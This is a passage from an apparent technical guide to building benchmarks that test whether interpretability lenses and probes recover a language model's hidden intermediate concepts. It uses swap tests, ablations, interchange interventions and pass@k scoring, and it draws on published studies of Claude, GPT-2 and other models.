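The room puzzle has the same weakness. A solver can combine "red door, then blue door" into one move that leads from K to T, M to K, P to M and T to P. It can work out these four entries without knowing the starting room, then go straight from K to T without representing the intermediate room, M. This shortcut is less practical when there are hundreds of possible states, because the combined table needs an entry for each. Giving the starting room before the moves also helps a little, since a model that is given the starting room last can't track the person's location while it reads the moves.

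Liu and colleagues solved the problem by training the model to write down each state, but a benchmark for hidden intermediates can't do this. The builder can instead list in advance the results of other sensible groupings of the moves, and not penalise a lens for missing a state that those groupings skip. Many combined moves, such as "take the first cup to the end", have no single-word name, so even a lens that works well may be unable to show them.

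### Facts in a form the lens doesn't read

A model can also use the intended information without using the representation that a lens reads. For example, the Spanish-passage experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* covered four kinds of task, and only some of the answers followed the swap from Spanish to French.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
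|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains an added French sentence | Yes | Yes |

All four tasks depend on the language of the passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in each. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two tasks on almost every trial but had little effect on the other two.

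The researchers made the swap only at the question or instruction tokens. The passage tokens kept their original activations, so Claude could have continued in Spanish by using those directly. This doesn't explain why the other answers changed, because Claude could have used the passage for those too. But it means the experiment doesn't show where Claude got the information for the continuation.

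In the line-length experiment, the lens showed numbers when Claude answered questions about the length of a line, but not when it continued the passage. The researchers also applied a swap that would turn any number in the forties into the corresponding number in the sixties, and the line breaks in the continuation didn't move. This result was almost inevitable, because with no numbers in the lens, the swap had almost nothing to change. Claude must have represented the line length in some form to use it, but the lens didn't show that form.

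When the question was about the length of a line, the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, close to the 66 that an exact swap would have given. When the question was about the first letter of the length, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", which is correct for any number in the sixties. The results were similar across eleven passages.

Numbers may be particularly hard to capture with a lens based on words. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 192 cases, such as replacing France with China in a question about France's capital. The new answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They suggest the model may compute with small numbers outside the representations the lens reads, or may represent them in directions that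 don't match the number tokens. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models make the second explanation plausible, because a number represented across several circles need not line up with the direction for one word.

Models are most likely to bypass the intermediate on tasks that need only recognition or selection. The Anthropic researchers suppressed the most active concepts in the lens on 14 kinds of task. This hardly affected performance at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions or picking the odd one out, but it reduced performance much more at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies and translating. A benchmark builder should therefore ask the model to produce something from the intermediate, such as the word for "hello", rather than to continue a text or choose between options. If continuation is the behaviour being studied, a probe trained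 on that task may find information that a lens misses.

### Extra steps that make no difference

Latent reasoning models feed their activations back in as extra inputs, called *latent tokens*, before answering. The model supposedly does its reasoning at those positions, so they seem like a natural place to look for the intermediates.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether latent reasoning models need their latent tokens. They studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, each applied to two small models that used six latent tokens. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five tokens and forced the model to answer. Two of the test sets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, contain logic problems that ask whether something belongs to a category, given a list of rules, and nominally take three to six steps. On these problems, the models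 almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all six. Models trained to write out their reasoning needed 47 to 98 percent of it to reach a stable answer.

Models that used latent tokens often scored higher than those that didn't. On ProsQA, for example, a version of GPT-2 Small trained with Coconut scored 98 percent, compared with 76 percent for one trained to answer immediately. But the Coconut model had also learned from worked solutions, which the other model never saw. When the researchers trained single models that could answer either way, the two methods scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on both sets of logic problems. The worked solutions had apparently taught the models to solve the problems while reading them, or to find some easier cue.

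On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, stopping early did change the answers. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords that take 10 minutes each and eight sudokus that take 5 minutes each. Decoding the latent tokens into the output vocabulary gave 30, then 40, then the total, 70. Depending on the model, this method recovered a complete correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems the model answered correctly.

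Any benchmark that reads a model at fixed positions can run the same check by removing those positions and seeing whether the answer changes. For a latent reasoning model, the builder stops the model before the first latent token and drops prompts whose answers don't change. For an ordinary model that receives 300 filler tokens after the question, the builder removes the filler. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need those positions, so a lens's failure to find "spider" there isn't necessarily an error. The model may have identified the spider while reading "webs", or it may not have identified it at all.

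## Testing whether the model uses the intermediate

The model reliably answers 168 of the builder's prompts, but it may answer some of them without using the intended intermediate, for example by adding up associations. To find out, the builder has to look inside the model. A probe can show that the activations contain the intermediate. Removing the intermediate (ablation) gives somewhat stronger evidence that the model uses it, and swapping it for a different one gives the strongest.

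### Decoding the intermediate with a probe

If a probe can distinguish prompts about spiders from prompts about other animals, the activations contain enough information to separate them. But the probe may have learned to do the task itself, for instance by associating "webs" with the spider label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. Their probes labeled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The researchers then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict those labels. ELMo can't have computed these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its label.

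| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*. The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorize almost any labeling, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

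A benchmark builder can run the same control by assigning each description a random animal, so that "spins webs" goes with "horse" and "barks" with "crab". If a probe learns these pairs as easily as the real ones, it is probably memorizing descriptions. A simpler safeguard is to test the probe on descriptions left out of its training data, such as "the animal that bit Peter Parker".

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label is the same in both uses, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning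 will succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat it.

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help. A probe of that model could still tell past from present in 82.8 percent of test sentences, compared with 82.9 percent for a probe of a similar model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word vectors that the models started with. When the models started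 with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 63 percent in both versions, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

They also made an artificial task in which a model had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The networks were small and of an older kind than transformers. A large language model learns from text on many subjects, so it is probably even more likely to represent information that a particular prompt doesn't require.

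### Removing the intermediate

Ablation tests whether the model needs what the probe found. If v is a vector of length 1 that represents "spider" and h is the activation, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v,

which removes everything in h that points along v. If the model was using the spider, its answer should get worse.

Ravichander and colleagues explain that removing information from a model is more informative when the model can still do the task, because this shows it didn't need that information. If the model fails, the information may have been important, or removing it may have damaged something else.

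In practice, even a model that keeps answering correctly proves little, because ablation seldom removes the whole concept. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that lens vectors are noisy estimates of the directions a model really uses. Suppose the vector that a researcher removes has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Then 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the concept is still there. Parts of the network that are normally inactive may also take over when another part stops working, a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

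Ablation needs at least two precautions. One is to remove an unrelated concept of similar size from the same prompt, to see how much damage any removal does. The other is to avoid removing the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suppressed the ten most active lens concepts at each position, except any that were among the model's ten most likely outputs.

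But an ablation predicts only that the answer will get worse, and many kinds of damage could do that.

### Swapping one intermediate for another

A swap test is stronger because it predicts a particular new answer. Gurnee and colleagues carry it out in roughly this way:

1. Run the prompt normally and check that "spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers.
2. Choose an alternative of the same kind, such as "ant", and write down the answer it implies, 6.
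3. At every token, in a chosen range of layers, exchange the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether its top answer is now 6.

For the exchange, each word has a lens vector at each layer, and adding more of that vector makes the model more likely to say the word. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers find the amounts c₁ and c₂ for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes closest to the activation h. They then replace h with

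h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (5.6, 0.8, 3), and the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation then contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Exchanging these amounts gives h′ = (4, 4, 3). The third number stays the same because neither vector involves it. Finding both amounts together is important because related words have overlapping vectors. Measuring "ant" by itself, as v₂ · h, would give 4 instead of 1, with 3 of the 4 coming from its overlap with "spider".

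How strong the evidence from a successful swap is depends on the alternative chosen. "Dog" is convenient as a matched prompt but a poor choice for the swap, because if the swap merely removes the information about the animal, the model may default to 4, the most common number of legs. A swap to "ant" is less likely to succeed by accident.

This problem is worse in tasks with only two possible answers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to decide whether to repeat its last choice between A and B or switch, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the representations of the two strategies changed the answer, but any disruption might do that half the time. However, the swap changed A to B in one prompt and B to A in the other, so a preference for one letter can't explain both results.

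### Interchange interventions

The swap test is related to the *interchange intervention*, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The method compares a network with a simple program that might explain it. In their example, the network adds three numbers, and the program adds the first two and then adds the third to the result.

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the program's intermediate sum is 1 + 2 = 3 and its answer is 3 + 3 = 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9 and the answer is 9 + 6 = 15. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first run with 9 changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then does the same to the network by copying the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from its run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network also outputs 12, its behavior matches the program's under this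 intervention. When every such intervention on the program has a matching intervention on the network, the program is an *abstraction* of the network.

A network usually doesn't match the proposed program perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions that produce the output the program predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the general theory and uses this measure to assess how closely a program approximates a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions to train a network to follow a chosen program. The benchmark's tests should succeed on a network that follows the intended steps, so a benchmark builder could train a small network this way to check them.

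An interchange intervention can also distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. The copied activation might correlate with the third number, so a probe could read a 6 from it. But if the output is 12, the network is still taking its third number, 3, from the original input.

For the spider prompt, copying the whole activation at "barks" into the position of "webs" can't show whether this transferred the dog or just the answer, 4. A better source is "The number of wings on the animal that makes honey is", because a bee has four wings but six legs. If the model answers 6 after someone copies the activation at "honey" into the spider prompt, it has combined the new animal with the original question, since 6 is not the answer to either prompt.

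### What the swaps did in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues ran their lens swap on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer implied by the new intermediate became the model's top answer in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 40 to 67 percent for Haiku and 56 to 81 percent for the other two, so Haiku's lower rate may be partly due to chance.

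These swaps might succeed even if the model never uses the animal. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for 8, and the vector for "ant" with the vector for 6, replacing "spider" with "ant" would also add a little of the vector for 6. That alone might make the model say 6.

To test whether the animal swap worked only through a hidden answer component, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to look up the number of legs. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap worked, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

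Nanda argues that the same result makes parallel association unlikely. If the effect came from a shared "Frenchness", swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would work about equally well. But swapping the intermediate worked much better in the layers where the model should be using it. This was not the case on Qwen.

Another way to check whether the intermediate's vector contains the final answer is to apply one swap to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China. A swap that worked only because the France vector contained some "Paris" couldn't have changed all three answers. Those prompts named France, but a benchmark builder can run the same test with prompts that don't name the intermediate. If "scorpion" replaces "spider", the number of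 legs should still be 8, but the answer to whether the animal has a tail should change to yes.

### Which part of the representation matters

The swaps so far used the lens's own vectors, so they don't show whether other parts of the model's representation would have worked just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 two-hop prompts and the probes they had built from averaged activations, without the lens. They split each probe into a lens part and a remainder. The lens part is the best approximation to the probe they could make from 25 lens vectors, and it typically explains only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance.

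| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two intermediates | 60% |
| The lens part of each probe | 61% |
| The remainder of each probe | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the lens part at its original value | 6% |

The lens part of a representation that the researchers measured independently works about as well as the lens's vector for a single word (the results were 60 and 61 percent), so the effect doesn't depend on starting from that vector.

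The remainder contains most of the variance but changes only 28 percent of answers, compared with 61 percent for the component the lens reads. Later layers apparently use the remainder to rebuild the new intermediate in the form that the lens reads. When the researchers prevented this, the share of answers changed by the remainder fell from 28 to 6 percent.

This is good evidence that, on these prompts, Claude mainly uses the intermediate in a form that a lens can detect. However, keeping only prompts on which a Jacobian-lens swap works would bias a benchmark toward the Jacobian lens when comparing it with other methods. Swapping along the full direction of an independent probe reduces this bias.

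### Two intermediates in one sum

For a calculation with several steps, another useful test is the order in which the intermediates appear. In Opus 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues measured depth on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 100 (the last). None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in rank together until about layer 71, where their ranks separated. 42 reached the top rank about eight layers after 21.

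If the lens only showed numbers associated with the sum, there would be no obvious reason for them to appear in this order. But the steps may be less distinct than they look, because the researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, and a gap of eight on their scale is only about two measurements.

According to Nanda, the interventions that confirmed this order used vectors estimated without the lens, from average differences in activations. These vectors worked in the same bands of layers, which makes it much less likely that the order is a quirk of the lens.

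### Directions that open an unused route

Makelov and colleagues showed that changing part of an activation can produce the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output ignores the first unit and adds twice the second to the third.

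The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although the network normally uses only the third unit.

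They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model works out which of two named people received something. They trained two directions to change the model's answer, one in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent, the preference is gone, and above that the model favors the wrong name on average.

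| What they replaced | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers call this an *interpretability illusion*. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

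Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They show that the check can also reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the input, but removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output makes patching from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift too small to change the answer still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer.

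This disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for, but comparing the swap with replacing the whole activation is useful either way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at that location. A benchmark builder should therefore report both results. If the swap changes the answer but copying the whole activation from a prompt like the honey one does not, the swap may be working through a route the model does not normally use.

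Lens swaps are less prone to this problem than trained directions because they act on the residual stream, which every update at a given token passes through, and because the lens vectors are not trained to produce the predicted answer. But adding the lens vector for "ant" could still have an effect that the model's own representation of an ant would not have.

### Explanations that fit too easily

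To run an interchange intervention, a researcher needs a map from parts of an activation to variables in the program. The more flexible the map, the easier it is to find a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match essentially any program to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

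The experiments went further than the proof by finding matches in networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia language models with random weights on the same task about names. A flexible enough map gave 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on test examples, even though these models had not learned anything about names or sentences. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, came close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training.

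One response is to allow only linear maps, but some representations may not be linear, and a linear test would miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They also caution that the proof shows only that a matching map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

A lens swap uses two fixed vectors at each layer and fits nothing to the benchmark's answers, so it has very little of this flexibility. A builder who does train a map should also train one on a copy of the model with random weights. If both do well, the result reflects the map more than the model. It also helps to test the map on intermediates outside its training data, such as crabs and horses if it was trained on spiders, ants and dogs.

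Several explanations can pass even strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Programs can compute XOR through different intermediates. One program checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

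The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. In a separate search, they used interchange interventions to test two candidate programs and found 159 perfect matches between the programs' variables and the network's units, including some for each program. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions.

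Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models, and that it is reasonable to value an explanation for its predictions even if other explanations also fit. A benchmark builder can usually take this position. The builder needs to know that changing a representation of the spider changes the answer as predicted, even if "arachnid" might describe that representation as well as "spider" does. Asking about legs, tails and habitats after the same swap rules out many of the alternatives.

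### When a swap fails

The swap failed on 30 percent of the 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5. The model didn't necessarily take a shortcut on all of these, because a swap can fail for several other reasons, most of which can be checked.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The vector doesn't match the model's representation well | Try a direction from an independent probe |
| The swap is too weak | Double its strength |
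| The model has already used the intermediate by that layer | Start the swap earlier |
| The model has another copy of the intermediate elsewhere | Swap at every token |
| The model doesn't know the fact about the alternative | Ask for that fact directly |
| The model took a shortcut | Apply the same swap to another question about the same intermediate |

In Anthropic's swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, failures were concentrated among concepts only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues measured presence as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector. Weak presence may mean that the model wasn't using the concept, or that the lens vector was a poor estimate of the concept's direction. Swaps succeeded more often at double strength, so at least some of the original failures came from the intervention.

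The last check in the table gives the best evidence of a shortcut. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer about where the animal lives but not its answer about how many legs it has, the swap works, and the model must be getting the number of legs from somewhere else, perhaps directly from "webs".

Suppose the builder now runs swap tests on the 168 prompts, using directions from independent probes. The answer changes as predicted in 118 of them, or 70 percent. As a control, the builder swaps two unrelated concepts in each prompt, and the predicted answer appears in only 3.

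The builder can also compare the groups of prompts that earlier steps marked as suspicious. The two kinds of mark overlap.

| Group | Prompts | Successful swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public document contains both the name and the answer | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| No mark for a shared document | 120 | 89 | 74% |
| The question asks for a capital, currency or language | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Other questions | 108 | 82 | 76% |

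Swaps fail more often in both suspicious groups, as one would expect if the model had memorized some of those answers or reached them by association. The gaps are too small to confirm this with this many prompts. Most swaps in these groups still succeed, so dropping every marked prompt would have discarded many good ones.

For the 50 failures, the builder applies the same swap to a second question about each intermediate. In 16 cases the second answer changes as predicted, so the model probably reached the original answer by a shortcut. In the other 34, neither answer changes, and the builder can't tell whether the model skipped the intermediate or the swap failed to replace it.

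## Scoring an interpretability method on the finished tasks

The builder now has 168 prompts that the model answers reliably, and swap tests suggest that it uses the intended intermediate on 118 of them. The next step is to run an interpretability method on the prompts and count how often the method shows the right word.

### From rankings to a score

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer, so scoring it requires a cutoff for how high an intermediate such as "spider" must rank to count as found. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* counts an intermediate as recovered at k if it is among the top k words at any layer, at a position chosen in advance. *Pass@k* is the share of intermediates recovered at k. If the best rank of "spider" across layers is 3, it is recovered at k = 5 but not at k = 1.

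Any single k is arbitrary, so Gurnee and colleagues calculate pass@k for a range of values and take the area under the curve. They plot k on a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 1 to 10 the same weight as the step from 10 to 100, and scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If r is the best rank on a prompt and K is the largest k in the range, that prompt contributes about

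1 − log r / log K,

or 0 if r is greater than K. The area is the average of these contributions. Here are four prompts with K = 1,000:

| Best rank at any layer | Contribution to the area |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

The area is 0.60, while pass@1 is 25 percent, pass@10 is 50 percent and pass@100 is 75 percent.

Two different lenses can have the same area. A lens that ranks the intermediate first on half the prompts and far from the top on the rest has an area of 0.50, and so does a lens that ranks it about 32nd on every prompt. Someone who reads only the top ten words would never see the intermediate with the second lens. It therefore helps to publish the whole curve, or at least pass@k for the number of words people will read.

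Counting a success at any layer is generous, because the top ten words across 34 layers give the intermediate 340 places to appear. If the rankings were random, a given word from a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens would still appear only about 0.13 percent of the time, but lens readouts favor words related to the text. A better estimate of luck is how often the lens shows a wrong intermediate of the same kind, such as "dog" on the spider prompt. The matched prompts already supply a wrong intermediate for each item.

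This control also catches words that a method shows regardless of the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues tested their template lens, which can name whole words that the tokenizer splits, a small set of words kept appearing near the top for unrelated texts, so they filtered them out. If "fear" had been one of those words and had stayed in, the lens would have passed every prompt about fear without detecting anything.

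### Three lenses on the same prompts

The Jacobian lens did best on all six of Anthropic's sets by the area measure. Its lead over the logit lens was large on the multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo sets, but small on multihop and association. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on poetry and association.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote the prompts and also used them to compare several versions of their Jacobian lens. Their default version was slightly better than the others at showing intermediates, but all the versions scored about the same, so the choice of version can't explain much of the Jacobian lens's lead. The small gap between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on the multihop set matters more in practice to a builder with two-hop prompts. The logit lens needs no fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice. Nanda likewise summarizes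 their claim as saying that both lenses work and the Jacobian lens works better. Any new lens should have to beat the logit lens on the builder's prompts.

The prompt about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun shows how the lenses differ. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

| Lens | Highest-ranked words as depth increases |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
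| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below depth 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from depth 38 onward |

The tuned lens skips "Mars" because researchers train it to predict the model's final output, which favors "red" over "Mars" at the top of its list. "Mars" still appears lower on the list in some layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the lens, reports that it was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The lens's correction at each layer is a linear map plus a constant.

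In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that its linear part leaves the activation almost unchanged there. Nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant it adds, which is the same for every input. Deeper in the network, the lens seems to pick up early signs of what kind of word the answer will be and then show the most likely word of that kind. This also explains its failure on poetry and association, where the next token at the chosen position is only a line break or a period.

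A lens can give a good readout without finding the direction the model computes with, so Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by intervention. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors also succeeded more often in all three Claude models they tested.

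Anyone who gets a poor score from a lens should first rule out a programming error. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes two checks. The first replaces the Jacobian lens's matrix with the identity matrix, which should make its output identical to the logit lens's, and it did. The second compares the measured effect of small changes to the activations with the calculated effect, and the relative error was less than one in a million. These checks make a bug in the lens unlikely, but GPT-2 is a weak model and may not form many of the intermediates that a larger model does.

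Many new lenses have appeared since Anthropic's paper. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of them and recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for such lenses, as a guide to the tasks they should do well on. Under its loose definition, a lens's output is "somewhat human-interpretable" and "maybe causally relevant". Pass@k tests interpretability more directly than causal relevance.

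### Methods that look for a variable

Some methods look for the part of an activation that holds a variable, such as the carry in an addition, rather than producing words. A builder has to score these methods by intervention. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, an entrant submits a location in the network and a *featurizer*, a function that rewrites the activation there as a set of features.

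Mueller and colleagues compared three kinds of features. *Neurons* here are the individual numbers in the activation. A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without concept labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Distributed alignment search* uses pairs of prompts with known answers to learn the directions along which a swap has the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

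The first result is partly built in, because distributed alignment search trains on the same kind of success that the benchmark measures. The method also needs someone to propose the variable first, so it can't discover an intermediate that nobody thought of. The result for sparse autoencoders is more surprising, since researchers developed them to separate concepts that neurons mix together. Perhaps an autoencoder trained on general text spreads a variable like the carry over many features, or has no feature for it. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

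*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes other researchers' attempts to beat these results. Four teams submitted ten methods across two tracks, one for finding variables and one for finding the components that matter to a task. In the variable track, methods that used non-linear functions improved substantially on earlier ones. This improvement is hard to interpret without each method's score on a copy of the model with random weights, given the proof by Sutter and colleagues about flexible maps.

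### When the lens misses

Suppose the builder runs a lens on the 168 prompts and counts an intermediate as found if it is among the top ten words at any layer. The lens finds 101 of them.

| Swap test | Prompts | Intermediates found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 118 | 94 | 80% |
| Failed | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| All | 168 | 101 | 60% |

The overall score of 60 percent depends on the model as well as the lens. If the model used the intended intermediate on only half the prompts, the same lens would score (80 + 14)/2 = 47 percent. The 80 percent figure is a fairer measure of the lens, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 86 percent.

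On the 50 prompts that failed the swap test, the method may be correct when it doesn't find the intermediate word. The model probably took a shortcut on 16 of them, and the other 34 are undecided. A model can represent an intermediate without using it, so the builder doesn't count the 43 misses as successes or the 7 finds as false alarms. The builder leaves these prompts out of the main score and reports them separately.

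The lens missed the intermediate on 24 of the 118 prompts. A shortcut is an unlikely explanation, because the model seems to use the intermediate on these prompts. Another possibility is that the lens was applied at the wrong token. The swap test changed the activations at every token, but the lens was applied at only one. If the model identifies the spider at "is" instead of "webs", the swap test would succeed even though the lens missed the intermediate.

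The model may also use a concept that has no single-token name. The builder removed intermediates that the tokenizer splits, but on the leg question the model might use "arachnid" instead of "spider", and a tokenizer may split "arachnid". The Jacobian lens would then show at most a fragment of the word, which a reader could easily overlook.

A template lens can check for this. The one published in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* for Qwen 3.6 27B has directions for 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and a larger version adds several hundred phrases. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. Anthropic's version takes a few hundred runs of the model for each word and, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

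Suppose the builder finds that 7 of the 24 missing intermediates appear at another position, and that the template lens shows a coarser concept such as "arachnid" in 5 more. The other 12 are probably failures of the lens. The score stays at 94 of 118, because searching more places after a miss makes a chance match more likely. But the breakdown suggests that choosing better positions might help almost as much as building a better lens.

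The builder should run a second lens on the same prompts and compare the two item by item. Suppose the second lens finds 85 of the 118. Both lenses find 75, only the first finds 19, and only the second finds 10. If the two were equally good, each of the 29 disagreements would be as likely to favor one lens as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 would happen about 14 percent of the time. This nine-prompt gap is therefore not enough to say which lens is better.

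### Keeping the scored method out of the selection

The 80 percent would mean much less if the builder had used the lens's own vectors for the swap test. When a lens has a poor vector for "spider", the swap tends to fail and the lens also tends to miss "spider" in its readout. The test would then remove many of the prompts on which the lens fails.

To see how large the effect could be, take the 118 prompts where the model uses the intermediate. The lens's readout succeeds on 94 of them and fails on 24. Suppose a swap with the lens's own vectors works on 90 of the 94 but on only 2 of the 24. If the builder keeps only the prompts where the swap works, 92 remain, and the readout succeeds on 90 of them. The lens's score would rise from 80 to 98 percent.

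If a second lens also finds 80 percent of the intermediates, but its misses are unrelated to the first one's, it will still score about 80 percent on these 92 prompts. The first lens will therefore look clearly better, although the two are equally good. If the builder had selected the prompts with the second lens instead, the second would look better.

The usual swap procedure makes this worse if it starts by checking that "spider" appears in the lens, because that check excludes every case where the lens missed the intermediate step.

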